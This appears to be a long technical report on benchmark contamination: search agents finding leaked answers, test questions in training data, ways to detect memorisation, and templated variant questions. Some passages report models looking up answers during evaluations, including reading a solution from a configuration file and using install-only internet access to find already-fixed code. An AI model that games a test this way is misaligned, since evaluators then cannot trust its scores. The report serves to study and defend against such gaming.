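| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

Scores were 19 to 26 points higher with correct answers planted than with wrong ones, so the models were clearly using the planted values. Part of that difference arises because the wrong answers lowered scores, so the gain from planting correct answers rather than none, 11 to 18 points, is a better estimate of how much a leak would raise a score. The leak also removed the larger Qwen model's 5-point lead over the smaller one. These models are from 2024, and HotpotQA mostly requires finding facts, so a strong model that can calculate an answer itself may rely less on what it finds.

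### Checking searches and tools

Evaluators can log an agent's searches and look for the answer in the pages it read. The simplest approach is to search the log for suspicious addresses, as Han and colleagues did, but this misses copies on sites that nobody thought to list. Another is to look for matching text. *Agent2World* (2025) tests agents that do research online and then write programs to simulate an environment. It checked whether the retrieved pages shared any run of ten words with the reference program, and found none in 50 cases from two benchmarks. This method suits long programs, but it would never detect a numerical answer such as 2.448, which is a single word.

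Wang and colleagues used an LLM judge to detect leaks. It counted a page as a leak only if the page contained the exact question with its answer beside it. People confirmed 95% of the leaks it reported on MedQA. On part of Medbullets, it found 83% of the leaks that people had found, though there were very few. The judge does not count pages that only help a reader deduce the answer. That is sensible for a medical guideline, but it means the judge can miss a source paper that states the same result in different words.

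An answer can also be split across pages. For the probe item, one page might give the first burn and another the second. When Luo and Peng divided the planted information between two sources, models still scored 12 to 15 points higher when it was correct than when it was wrong. A detector that looked for the question and answer on one page failed completely, and tended to rate leaked answers as less suspicious than those reached without a leak.

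Developers also miss cases of cheating. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved check found three more instances. To find such cases, CAISI recommends giving the intended solution to several language models that flag too much, then having people check what they flag. Using its own review tool, CAISI found that models had looked up the answer in at least 0.3% of attempts at Cybench, a set of computer security puzzles.

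Blocking sites known to host a benchmark prevents some leaks, but it can't cover unknown copies. Benchmark authors sometimes add a *canary string*, a unique marker that helps AI companies keep the dataset out of training. Han and colleagues found copies with the marker removed, and open copies of datasets whose owners had restricted access.

Limiting an agent to trusted sources prevents leaks only if the questions don't come from those sources. Valyu, an agent that appears to search mostly curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to 100 MedQA questions. Wang and colleagues then tested it on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, and found leaks on 65 of 100 questions according to the paper's appendix, or 78% according to its main text.

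Even without internet access, models can find answers stored next to the question. CAISI discovered that models had read the solution to one puzzle in a configuration file. Reference answers and grading programs should be on a separate system that the model's tools can't reach. Models can also find answers using internet access they were given for another purpose. CAISI had let models go online to install software during coding tests, and one of them looked up newer versions of the code in which the bug was already fixed. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, while its security tests let models install software and visit a list of approved sites.

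### When looking up the answer is part of the job

A benchmark for research assistants might reasonably reward a model for looking up a known result, just as an engineer should look up the figure for a standard orbital transfer. *FormalProofBench* (2026), a set of 200 advanced undergraduate and graduate problems to prove in Lean, deliberately includes a search tool. Some of the proofs depend on theorems only recently added to Lean's library, and *FormalProofBench* counts finding them as a skill worth testing.

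Han and colleagues argue that Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA are meant to test reasoning and knowledge rather than search, and they recommend testing search agents on benchmarks made for search, such as BrowseComp. CAISI's criterion is whether the information would be available in the real situation that the test imitates. By that standard, a model answering a physics question may read earlier papers but not an answer key, because a physicist working on a new problem would have only the papers. The source paper is harder to classify. It wouldn't exist yet for someone doing the original research, but someone who only needed the result would naturally look there.

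The benchmark therefore has to specify which situation it imitates and what the model may look up. CAISI had to rewrite a rule that banned all additional information about a software flaw, because the rule also stopped models from reading the program's source code, which a human expert would read. The new rule allows the source code but not published analyses of the flaw. A physics benchmark could similarly allow textbooks and earlier papers but exclude the paper the question came from and later work that repeats its result. Evaluators would still have to read the logs and fail any attempt that broke the rule, since otherwise a model could score higher by ignoring it.

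## Test questions in the training data

Researchers can measure how much contamination raises scores by deliberately adding test questions to a model's training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with varying numbers of copies of the MATH test set. The models did better on MATH as the number of copies increased. Outsiders can't repeat this experiment on a commercial model, so they have to search its training data, which few companies publish, or infer contamination from the model's behaviour.

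### How test items get into training data

A developer can train a model on test questions by accident, because copies of a question take many forms. The table uses the kettle question as an example.

| Route | What the training data might contain |
|---|---|
| Textbooks and solution sites | The question with a worked solution |
| Public datasets | The whole test file, with questions and answers in order |
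| A shared source | Questions from the collection that also supplied the test |
| Rewording | "How long does a 2 kW kettle take to bring 1.5 litres of tap water at 20 °C to the boil?" |
| Translation | The same question in German |
| Synthetic data | A near copy written by another model that had seen the original |

Public test sets spread to other repositories, forums and derived datasets within months, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas et al., 2026). Restricting access to a benchmark doesn't fully prevent this, because a developer may train a new model on the output of an older one that was exposed to the questions.

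In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the logic test and part of the training data came from the same pool of puzzles. The researchers' script checked the other sources for overlap but skipped this one because they had assumed it was used only for testing. As a result, 175 of the 450 test items shared a run of 13 words with the training data. Removing those items changed the scores of different versions of the model by between 0.7 and 22.2 points, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not have corrected the ranking.

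*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) uses the term *semantic duplicate* for a training example that has the same meaning as a test item but different wording. A model that benefits from semantic duplicates has done more than memorise a string of words, but it may still lack the general ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Semantic duplicates are also much harder to find than exact copies.

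### Matching word sequences

A developer can search the training data for test questions. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, describes a typical filter:

1. Take about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each benchmark item.
2. Search for them in every training example, ignoring capital letters.
3. Discard the example if it contains at least half the phrases from any one item.

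Together with other checks, this removed 4,187 examples from a collection of about 9 million.

The kettle question has 44 words, so it contains 37 overlapping eight-word phrases. A copy that changes 2,000 watts to 2,200 still contains 35 of them, so the filter would discard it. The reworded version in the table contains none, so it would pass the filter, as would a translation, even though the answer is still about 251 seconds.

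Searching for shorter phrases catches more copies but causes more false alarms. *SRPO* (2026) searched for matching runs of eight tokens (words or parts of words) and flagged three items in MATH-500, a widely used selection of 500 MATH problems. All three were false alarms caused by stock phrases such as "find the value of x such that".

Outsiders can't search the training data for test questions unless the developer publishes it. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues found in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) that developers had reported the overlap between training and test data for only nine of 30 models.

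### Asking a model to finish the question

Outsiders can also cut a test question short and ask the model to continue it. A model that has memorised the question may supply the missing words exactly. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. The table shows how often the continuation matched the rest of the question word for word.

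| Question set | Items | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shown 80% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shown 60% | Llama-3.1-8B, shown 80% | Llama-3.1-8B, shown 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 17.8% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.7% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |

The newer question sets serve as a control. Both models could finish some AIME 2025 questions when they saw 80% of the text, which suggests that the endings of competition questions are partly predictable. With 60% of the text, neither model could finish any AIME 2025 questions, but Qwen finished 54.6% of those in MATH-500, which is very strong evidence of memorisation. Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions after seeing only 60% of each. Llama answered 2.4% of them correctly, and Qwen answered 2.0%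 correctly on LiveMathBench.

This contamination had already misled researchers. Several teams had reported that Qwen2.5 got better at mathematics when they rewarded its answers at random during training. Wu and colleagues reproduced the gains on MATH-500, but on long, newly generated arithmetic problems only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They conclude that random rewards helped the model retrieve memorised answers. The arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500's competition problems in more than their novelty, so this comparison alone doesn't show that memorisation explains the gains, but the completion results make that explanation convincing.

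The completion test depends on exact wording. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of the text of questions from the GSM8K training set, which its developers had used to train it. Within 16 attempts, the model correctly answered 40% of the questions in their original wording but only 18% of the reworded ones. If a developer had trained on reworded questions and an evaluator tested the originals, the test would miss much of the contamination for the same reason.

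A stricter test doesn't show the model any part of the question being checked. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out that item's complete question and reference answer.

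Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 80.1% of the GSM8K test set and 34.6% of GPQA's main set. It sometimes continued through a test file in order, and it reproduced a spelling mistake from a coding benchmark. This is hard to explain unless the model had trained on the test files or copies of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 0.8% of GSM8K and none of the GPQA items. A model that writes out no test questions may still have memorised some that the prompt used here doesn't bring out.

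The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE fell from first place, with 85.2, to last, with 68.6. This method exaggerates the effect of contamination, because a model might have solved a leaked item anyway. On GSM8K, the adjustment cut ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. But only 19.9% of the items could still earn credit, so ERNIE must have solved about 86% of those, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. The 6-point difference may understate the effect, because ERNIE may also have memorised some items that it didn't write out.

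### Comparing old questions with new ones

A model can't have trained on questions written after its *cutoff*, the date its training data ends. Evaluators can therefore compare its scores on questions from before and after the cutoff. A sharp drop on the newer questions suggests contamination, provided they are no harder. The MathArena project avoids contamination by testing models on problems from new mathematics competitions soon after the competitions take place.

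A single competition has too few problems for a precise comparison. If a model has an 80% chance of solving any AIME problem, the difference between its scores on two years' 30-problem sets has a 95% margin of error of about 20 points, even if the sets are equally hard. The completion test gives a clearer result because a model that hasn't seen the questions can complete almost none of them. When shown 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math completed six of the 30 questions from AIME 2024 and none from AIME 2025.

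Questions published after a model's stated training cutoff may still overlap with its training data. Developers may add newer material in the later stages of training, and a new competition problem may closely resemble an old one.

Researchers can write new questions to match an old benchmark instead of waiting for new ones to appear. GSM1k, for example, is a set of new school word problems modelled on GSM8K. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a 13% drop in accuracy for a Mistral model on an imitation of this kind that was not in its training data. If each set has about 1,000 questions and the model scores near 80%, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 3.5 points.

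The new questions must also be as difficult as the old ones, which is hard to guarantee. Testing many models helps to distinguish contamination from a difference in difficulty. If the new questions are harder, most models should score lower on them, while contamination causes a drop only for models that had seen the old questions.

### Forbidding written reasoning

Memorisation can go undetected when a model is strong enough to solve the questions anyway. When Lan and colleagues let Qwen2.5-Math write out its working, it scored 95.8% on GSM8K training questions and 96.2% on variants with new numbers and wording, so the scores don't show that it had trained on the first set.

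The researchers therefore forbid written reasoning. For models with public weights, they start the reply with "The final answer is" and an open box, so the model has to fill in the answer immediately. They ask closed models to give only the answer. They then compare accuracy on the original questions with accuracy on the variants.

| Questions | Original | Same numbers, new wording | New numbers and wording |
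|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K training set | 45.8% | 42.0% | 33.4% |
| MATH training set | 53.1% | 47.1% | 35.3% |
| GSM1k, published after the cutoff | 23.5% | – | 22.0% |

A memorised answer is still correct when a question is reworded, but not when its numbers change the answer. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math on reworded copies of half of Omni-MATH. Without reasoning, it scored 26.1% on the original questions from that half and 17.5% on the variants. On the other half, the gap was only 1.5 points.

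A language model wrote the variants. If its new numbers were harder to work with without writing out steps, even a model that had never seen the originals would do worse on the variants. The researchers allowed full reasoning to check that the two versions were equally difficult, but scores were near 96%, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. The small gaps on GSM1k and the unused half of Omni-MATH are more reassuring.

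They convert each gap into a measure called contamination confidence. It starts from the p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large if the model were clean:

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

confidence = B / (B + 1)

A p-value of 0.05 gives a confidence of 0.71. If p is above about 0.37, the confidence is 0.5, which means there is no evidence either way. The formula assumes a prior probability of 0.5 that the model is contaminated. B is the strongest support for contamination that the p-value allows, so the confidence is an upper limit on the probability of contamination rather than the probability itself.

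On MATH-500, GPT-4o scored 38.0% on the originals and 32.9% on the variants, for a confidence of 0.98. GPT-5.1 scored 39.6% and 37.6%, for a confidence of 0.55, and Lan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had probably filtered its training data more aggressively. They may be right, but the result doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was clean. The accuracy test also gave a confidence of only 0.52 for Qwen2.5-Math on the same benchmark, although Wu and colleagues had found that a version of that model could complete more than half the questions. Qwen's contamination showed up clearly only in the probabilities it assigned to each answer, which Lan and colleagues could not obtain for the GPT models.

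The method may become harder to use on closed models, because outsiders can instruct a model not to reason but may be unable to check whether it reasoned anyway.

### Reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open language model for German and English. Outsiders who examined its training data found reworded questions from GPQA, including the Diamond subset, in English and in machine-translated German.

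The developers confirmed this in a revised report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026). They explain that they had meant to include reworded practice questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training portion, but Hugging Face labels its only file "train" by default. The developers' program selected files by label, so it took the test questions. It also took test questions from three other benchmarks in the same way, but the team did not use those benchmarks to evaluate the model.

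The developers had watched the model's scores during training and noticed nothing unusual. Its GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, while its score on the coding benchmark HumanEval rose by 18.3 points. Nobody has reported training the same model without the GPQA questions, so it is unknown how much of the 11-point gain came from them.

A comparison with another model might have raised suspicion sooner. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported at launch that Soofi S beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. It led by only about 1 point on MMLU's science and mathematics questions and was slightly behind on MMLU-Pro. The large lead on GPQA Diamond would still have been ambiguous evidence of contamination, because Soofi S also led by 15 points on a mathematics test for which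 nobody has reported contamination.

The team removed GPQA from its results, recalculated every model's average and released a corrected dataset. It now checks every source against a list of approved files and searches the final training data for word sequences from its tests. The list addresses the cause of this incident, but the word search would probably have missed most of these questions because they had been reworded or translated.

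According to The Decoder, project members say the incident shows the value of openness, since outsiders could find the problem only because the data was public. This is a fair point, as the developers' own monitoring had missed it. The consortium also says that the affected material was a tiny part of the training data, but this is less reassuring, because GPQA's questions would be a tiny part of any large dataset even if each appeared many times. Ellamind, a member of the consortium, tested the model on questions it had withheld and reported that they confirmed the results, though a test by an outside organisation would carry more weight.

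### Keeping questions out of training

Canary strings, the markers described in the previous section, help only if developers look for them. A program that rewords each question separately would normally lose the marker.

Benchmark authors can also encrypt the test file and publish the key separately. This stops automated programs from collecting readable questions, but anyone who decrypts the file can repost the questions, and developers can still train on them.

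Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing benchmark questions as a language model's internal values instead of as text. A model calculates these values when it reads a question and uses them to write its reply. Benchmark developers would run each question through a widely used model and release the values with the reference answers. Other models would need a way to translate the values into their own internal form. In principle, evaluators could then test a model without giving anyone text to train on. The researchers estimate that MMLU would take up about 3.7 gigabytes in this format.

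This proposal faces serious objections. A model that can use the values to answer a question might also be able to repeat the question, which would undo the protection. The researchers suggest adding noise to make the question harder to recover, but noise could also change the model's answers. They also argue that the format prevents training, but a developer could keep the released values fixed and train the model to produce the reference answers that follow, which might raise its score on the protected benchmark.

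Writing new questions is a simpler defence, but it is expensive. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* that GPQA cost more than $120,000, or about $270 a question, and that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam set aside $500,000 for questions. Replacing the questions each season also makes scores from different years hard to compare. Evaluators can partly solve this by running some older models on each new set.

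### Rewriting existing questions

Rewriting an old benchmark is much cheaper. Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of doing it on ten models and five benchmarks. They first used three detection methods to select models that appeared clean, then deliberately trained them on the original questions. They judged each rewriting method by two measures:

- *Fidelity* is the share of questions on which a clean model's result, right or wrong, stays the same after rewriting.
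- *Resistance* is the share of rewritten questions on which the model's result stays the same after it trains on the originals.

Suppose a clean model answers six of ten questions correctly. When the questions are rewritten, it gets two of those six wrong and one of the other four right. Its accuracy falls by only 10 percentage points, but three of the ten results have changed, so fidelity is 0.7. If training the model on the original questions then changes two of its results on the rewritten ones, resistance is 0.8.

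The table shows some of the results after heavy contamination, in which the models trained on nothing but the benchmark for three rounds.

| Change to the questions | MMLU fidelity | MMLU resistance | GSM8K fidelity | GSM8K resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Translate into Chinese | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
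| Combine several kinds of rewriting | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Write a new question requiring analysis | 0.67 | 0.96 | – | – |

Lightly rewriting a test question provides almost no protection against memorisation. Writing a new question from the old one protects much better, but the result is no longer the same test. Heavy rewriting can also make the reference answer wrong. One method added "In the United States" to a question about the voting age, although the reference answer was that it depends on the country.

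None of the meaning-preserving methods significantly improved resistance on all five benchmarks, but some worked well on individual benchmarks. On RepliQA, whose questions are about invented people and events, translation into Chinese raised resistance from 0.60 to 0.96.

The resistance scores may also understate how well rewriting works. Training on GSM8K can teach a small model some arithmetic or a better answer format as well as particular answers. That training would then change the model's results on perfectly rewritten questions, even if it had no useful memory of the originals.

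### Private benchmarks and saturation

The strongest protection is a held-out set that model developers never see. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, nevertheless found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. They examined 60 text benchmarks and compared the best score on each, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

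saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. An index close to 1 means that the test can't reliably separate the top five models. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers calculate the standard error as if a benchmark with n items had only √n items. If the top scores on a 1,000-item benchmark are 90% and 86%, the index is 0.79 (high) with this adjustment and 0.0005 (very low) without it. The order of the 60 benchmarks was much the same under both methods, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category.

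The finding about private benchmarks is based on four of them, compared with 56 public ones. Overall, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. At that rate, there is a 7% chance that none of four would be, so even finding no saturated private benchmarks would have been weak evidence that privacy helps. The researchers compared the index itself, which contains more information than a yes-or-no count, but with four private benchmarks they could still detect only a very large difference. The study also looked at leaderboards at one point in time and didn't follow each benchmark to see how long it lasted.

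Saturation and contamination are different problems. Models can saturate a private benchmark because they have become good at the task, in which case their high scores are valid. They can also memorise a public benchmark to different degrees, which would spread out their scores and make the benchmark look unsaturated. The study gives benchmark designers a reason not to expect privacy to keep a test difficult, but it provides little evidence about whether privacy makes scores more trustworthy.

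### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Outsiders can't inspect a held-out set, so they have to trust the organisation that keeps it. Epoch AI has published 12 FrontierMath problems and normally reports scores on the private ones. It discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which may give OpenAI an advantage over the other companies whose models Epoch tests.

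OpenAI's access to the problems doesn't prove that it trained on them, and a company can benefit from seeing a test without doing so, for example by using it to choose between versions of a model or to decide which skills need more training. Epoch could look for an advantage by comparing models' scores on the problems OpenAI can see with their scores on those it can't. If OpenAI's lead over its competitors were clearly larger on the problems it can see, access would be a likely reason. With so few problems, anything but a large advantage would be hard to detect, especially on Tier 4, which now has 43.

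The recent scores are hard to explain by access to the problems alone. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of Tier 4, so if there were problems OpenAI couldn't see, the model solved nearly all of those too. It also resolved two of the open Erdős conjectures in Epoch's other benchmark, whose solutions couldn't have leaked because none existed. Access matters more for earlier results such as GPT-5 Pro's 13%, which represented only six solved problems. An advantage on two or three of them would have changed the score considerably.

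## Changing the numbers or the wording of known problems

A public benchmark can still supply questions that are not in any model's training data if a program changes the numbers every time. The program works from a *template*, an item whose numbers or names are variables, and each set of values gives a *variant* with its own reference answer. A model that scores lower on variants than on the originals may have memorised the originals. The lower score may also be due to harder arithmetic, faulty variants or chance, and researchers still disagree about how much each of these explains.

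### Making a template

To turn the probe item into a template, a writer first marks its five numbers as variables and gives each a range that includes the original value.

| Quantity | Original | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational parameter | 250,000 km³/s² | 100,000 to 400,000 |
| Inner orbit | 8,000 km | 7,000 to 12,000 |
| Outer orbit | 30,000 km | 20,000 to 60,000 |
| Planet's radius | 5,200 km | 3,000 to 6,500 |
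| Probe's mass | 900 kg | 200 to 2,000 |

The next step is to write a program that repeats the seven calculations of the original solution. It should return 2.448 km/s for the original values. For a gravitational parameter of 320,000 km³/s² and orbital radii of 9,000 and 45,000 km, it returns 2.862 km/s.

The program also has to reject values that make a bad question. A gravitational parameter of 400,000 km³/s² and a radius of 3,000 km would make the planet more than twice as dense as osmium, the densest metal. If the outer orbit's radius is less than about 2.5 times the inner one's, a model that wrongly subtracts the two circular speeds will still get an answer within a 5% tolerance. The writer might therefore require a ratio of at least three.

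A variant can also have the same answer as the original, so a model could pass from memory. For example, raising the gravitational parameter and both distances by 20% gives 2.448 km/s again. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) includes a template with this fault. It asks for the angle between two lines, and the slopes vary but the angle is always 45 degrees, as in the original.

The last step is to check that the variants are no harder than the original. The probe template is fairly safe because the original already has untidy square roots. But many exam problems have numbers that work out neatly, and random replacements usually don't. In *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues give a template based on a right triangle with short sides of 10 and 24, so the long side is exactly 26 and the cosine the question asks for is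 5/13. Their program draws each short side from the whole numbers 5 to 30, and only 24 of the 676 pairs give a whole number for the long side. With sides of 16 and 10, the solver has to take the square root of 356 and round the cosine to 0.85.

Linking the variables in a problem template can keep the arithmetic easy when the numbers change. In one of Yao and colleagues' templates, two cyclists ride towards each other from cities 45 miles apart, and the second cyclist's speed is always 30 mph minus the first's. Their combined speed is therefore always 30 mph, and they always meet after an hour and a half.

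### Keeping the method or changing it

Changing only the numbers in a known problem does not change the solution method, so it tests whether a model has memorised the answer but not whether it can choose a method.

A small change to the question can make the old method wrong. Suppose the outer orbit is 160,000 km from the planet's centre, the probe may use up to three burns, and it must stay within 1,000,000 km. The route with the smallest total velocity change now overshoots the target orbit, goes out to the limit and comes back. It needs 2.875 km/s, while the standard two-burn transfer needs 2.989 km/s. A model that applies the two-burn method without checking will answer 2.989 km/s. The two answers are only 4% apart, so this variant needs a tighter tolerance than the original template.

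The 2025 benchmark MATH-Perturb has simple and hard versions of competition problems, which differ in how deeply the original problem was changed. People wrote the changes by hand, so they could alter a problem's structure as well as its numbers, but this takes expert time and is difficult to do on a large scale.

*REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates one kind of method change. It hides a number in the question, supplies the original answer as a fact and asks for the hidden number. The reversed kettle question would give the heating time as 251 seconds and ask for the mass of the water. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrites each problem and then tries to solve the new version, which the program keeps only if the model's answer matches the hidden number.

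Rounding in a reversed item can cause a grader to reject correct work. The kettle's exact time is 251.16 seconds, so a solver who starts from 251 gets 1.499 kg, which a grader that requires exactly 1.5 will mark wrong.

Zhao and colleagues tested 20 open models, with ten attempts per problem, and found that reversing the problems did not consistently lower scores. On MATH-500, 12 models did better on the reversed problems, seven did worse and one stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1-32B fell from 56.8% to 37.5% on AIME 2024, while Gemma3-27B rose from 16.4% to 43.6% on AIME 2025. Guessing may explain part of such a rise, since the answer to a reversed problem is a number from the original question, which is often smaller than an AIME answer. The filter also removes reversed problems that Gemini can't solve.

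The results for individual problems are more informative than the averages. Models sometimes gave the original answer to a reversed problem, which is hard to explain without memorisation. Models from the same family also tended to fail on the same reversed problems. If those problems were simply harder, models from different families should have shared about as many failures.

### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known experiment with templates, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 school word problems in GSM8K and generated 50 variants of each. They checked ten variants of every template by hand, and looked again at any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. They also made harder versions with added conditions, such as a discount on bills over $10, and versions with an irrelevant clause. The table shows the scores of five of the 25 models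 they tested.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models could not reason logically and instead imitated solution steps from their training data. Even at the time, the scores in the first two columns did not support this for the strongest models, since GPT-4o's score barely changed and o1-mini's rose.

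Chance alone is more than enough to explain how much scores varied from one set of variants to another, which also struck the researchers. Gemma2-9b's best and worst results on the 50 sets were more than 12 points apart. With only 100 questions in each set and 79% accuracy, the usual formula gives a standard error of 4.1 points, which is larger than the actual spread between sets of 3.0 points.

Sampling error also affects the comparison with the originals. Gemma2-9b-it scored 87% on the 100 originals, with a 95% Wilson interval of 79.0% to 92.2%, which just includes its score on the variants. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested all 25 models and found that three did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. Two of those four results are doubtful because the published table gives Gemma-7b the same variant score as its instruction-tuned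 version, and also gives the two Llama 3 8B models matching scores, which looks like a copying error.

That test treats the originals and variants as unrelated questions, which makes real differences harder to detect. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. Scores changed significantly for eight of them. Chance would produce about one such result in 20 tests, so some of the drops are probably real, but most models showed no clear change.

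Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever the numbers, so any variation is a sign of missing understanding. This is a very strict standard, since people who understand a problem still make arithmetic slips.

Harder arithmetic explains part of the drop. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, a child has 62 toys in the original problem but between 100 and 500 in the variants. An ICLR blog post estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with these ranges and 86.6% with smaller ones. That 4.5-point difference comes from a single template, but it is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points over all the templates. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference was under a point.

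Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the variants have larger numbers overall. They measured each question's load by adding the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, so one extra digit adds about one. When they allowed for this load, the change in accuracy was no longer significant in four of the eight models. When the models wrote a program instead of calculating in words, larger numbers no longer affected accuracy. Phi-2 then did about as well on variants as on originals, which suggests its main weakness was arithmetic.

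Arithmetic errors do not explain every drop in score. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 98.9% of the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's replies were correct on GSM8K, compared with 98.3% on the variants. If each problem takes four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but the actual drop was 8. Długosz and colleagues also found no explanation other than learned patterns for the drops in Gemma-2-9b's and Mathstral-7B's scores.

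### Irrelevant clauses and rewording

The largest drops in accuracy came from adding irrelevant clauses, and they were too large to be explained by sampling error. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

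The variants may be flawed if a reasonable reader could think the added clause matters. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes an attempt to test this in March 2026. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant and approved only 117 of 945. In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's shots were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could change the total.

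The drops on the full set were close to those of 2024, but on the approved questions GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Faulty variants probably caused much of the original effect. How much is uncertain, because a judge model misled by a clause may label it relevant, and the filter would then remove exactly the questions that mislead models. The two judge models also disagreed often, with one keeping 12% of the questions and the other 36%.

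Rewording alone does little harm to strong models' performance. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) turned 100 GSM8K problems into 4,473 tests using paraphrases, spelling mistakes, new layouts and other changes. The stronger of the four models handled paraphrases, typing errors and layout changes well. All four did badly when the prompt included conflicting instructions or the problem rested on an impossible premise. They tended to solve the impossible problems instead of pointing out the flaw. Template writers should therefore check that random values never create an impossible situation, such as giving away more apples than there are.

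### Requiring every variant to be right

Some researchers give credit for a problem only if the model solves all its variants, reasoning that a model that understands the problem should solve it with any numbers. But this rule also penalises inconsistency that has nothing to do with memorisation. For example, a model that has memorised nothing and solves each of five variants independently with a probability of 80% has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting credit for the problem.

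Yao and colleagues score their variants both ways. They made templates from 86 of 100 problems in three American competitions (AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025) and used up to five variants of each. RV-Bench, by Hong and colleagues, has 230 templates with five variants each, half from MATH and half from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The last column of the table shows the all-correct score a model would get if every variant were equally hard for it.

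| Model and source of problems | Originals | Average over variants | All variants correct | Average⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC 2023 | 36.9% | 22.7% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Light-R1-7B-DS, AMC 2023 | 78.6% | 75.8% | 54.9% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, AIME 2025 | 81.5% | 75.2% | 61.3% | 24% |
| o4-mini (high effort), AIME 2025 | 93.4% | 87.0% | 76.7% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, MATH | 83.5% | 76.7% | 57.4% | 27% |
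| DeepSeek-R1, MATH | 100% | 92.5% | 85.2% | 68% |
| o3-mini, MATH | 97.4% | 92.5% | 82.6% | 68% |
| o3-mini, LeetCode | 82.6% | 77.6% | 61.7% | 28% |

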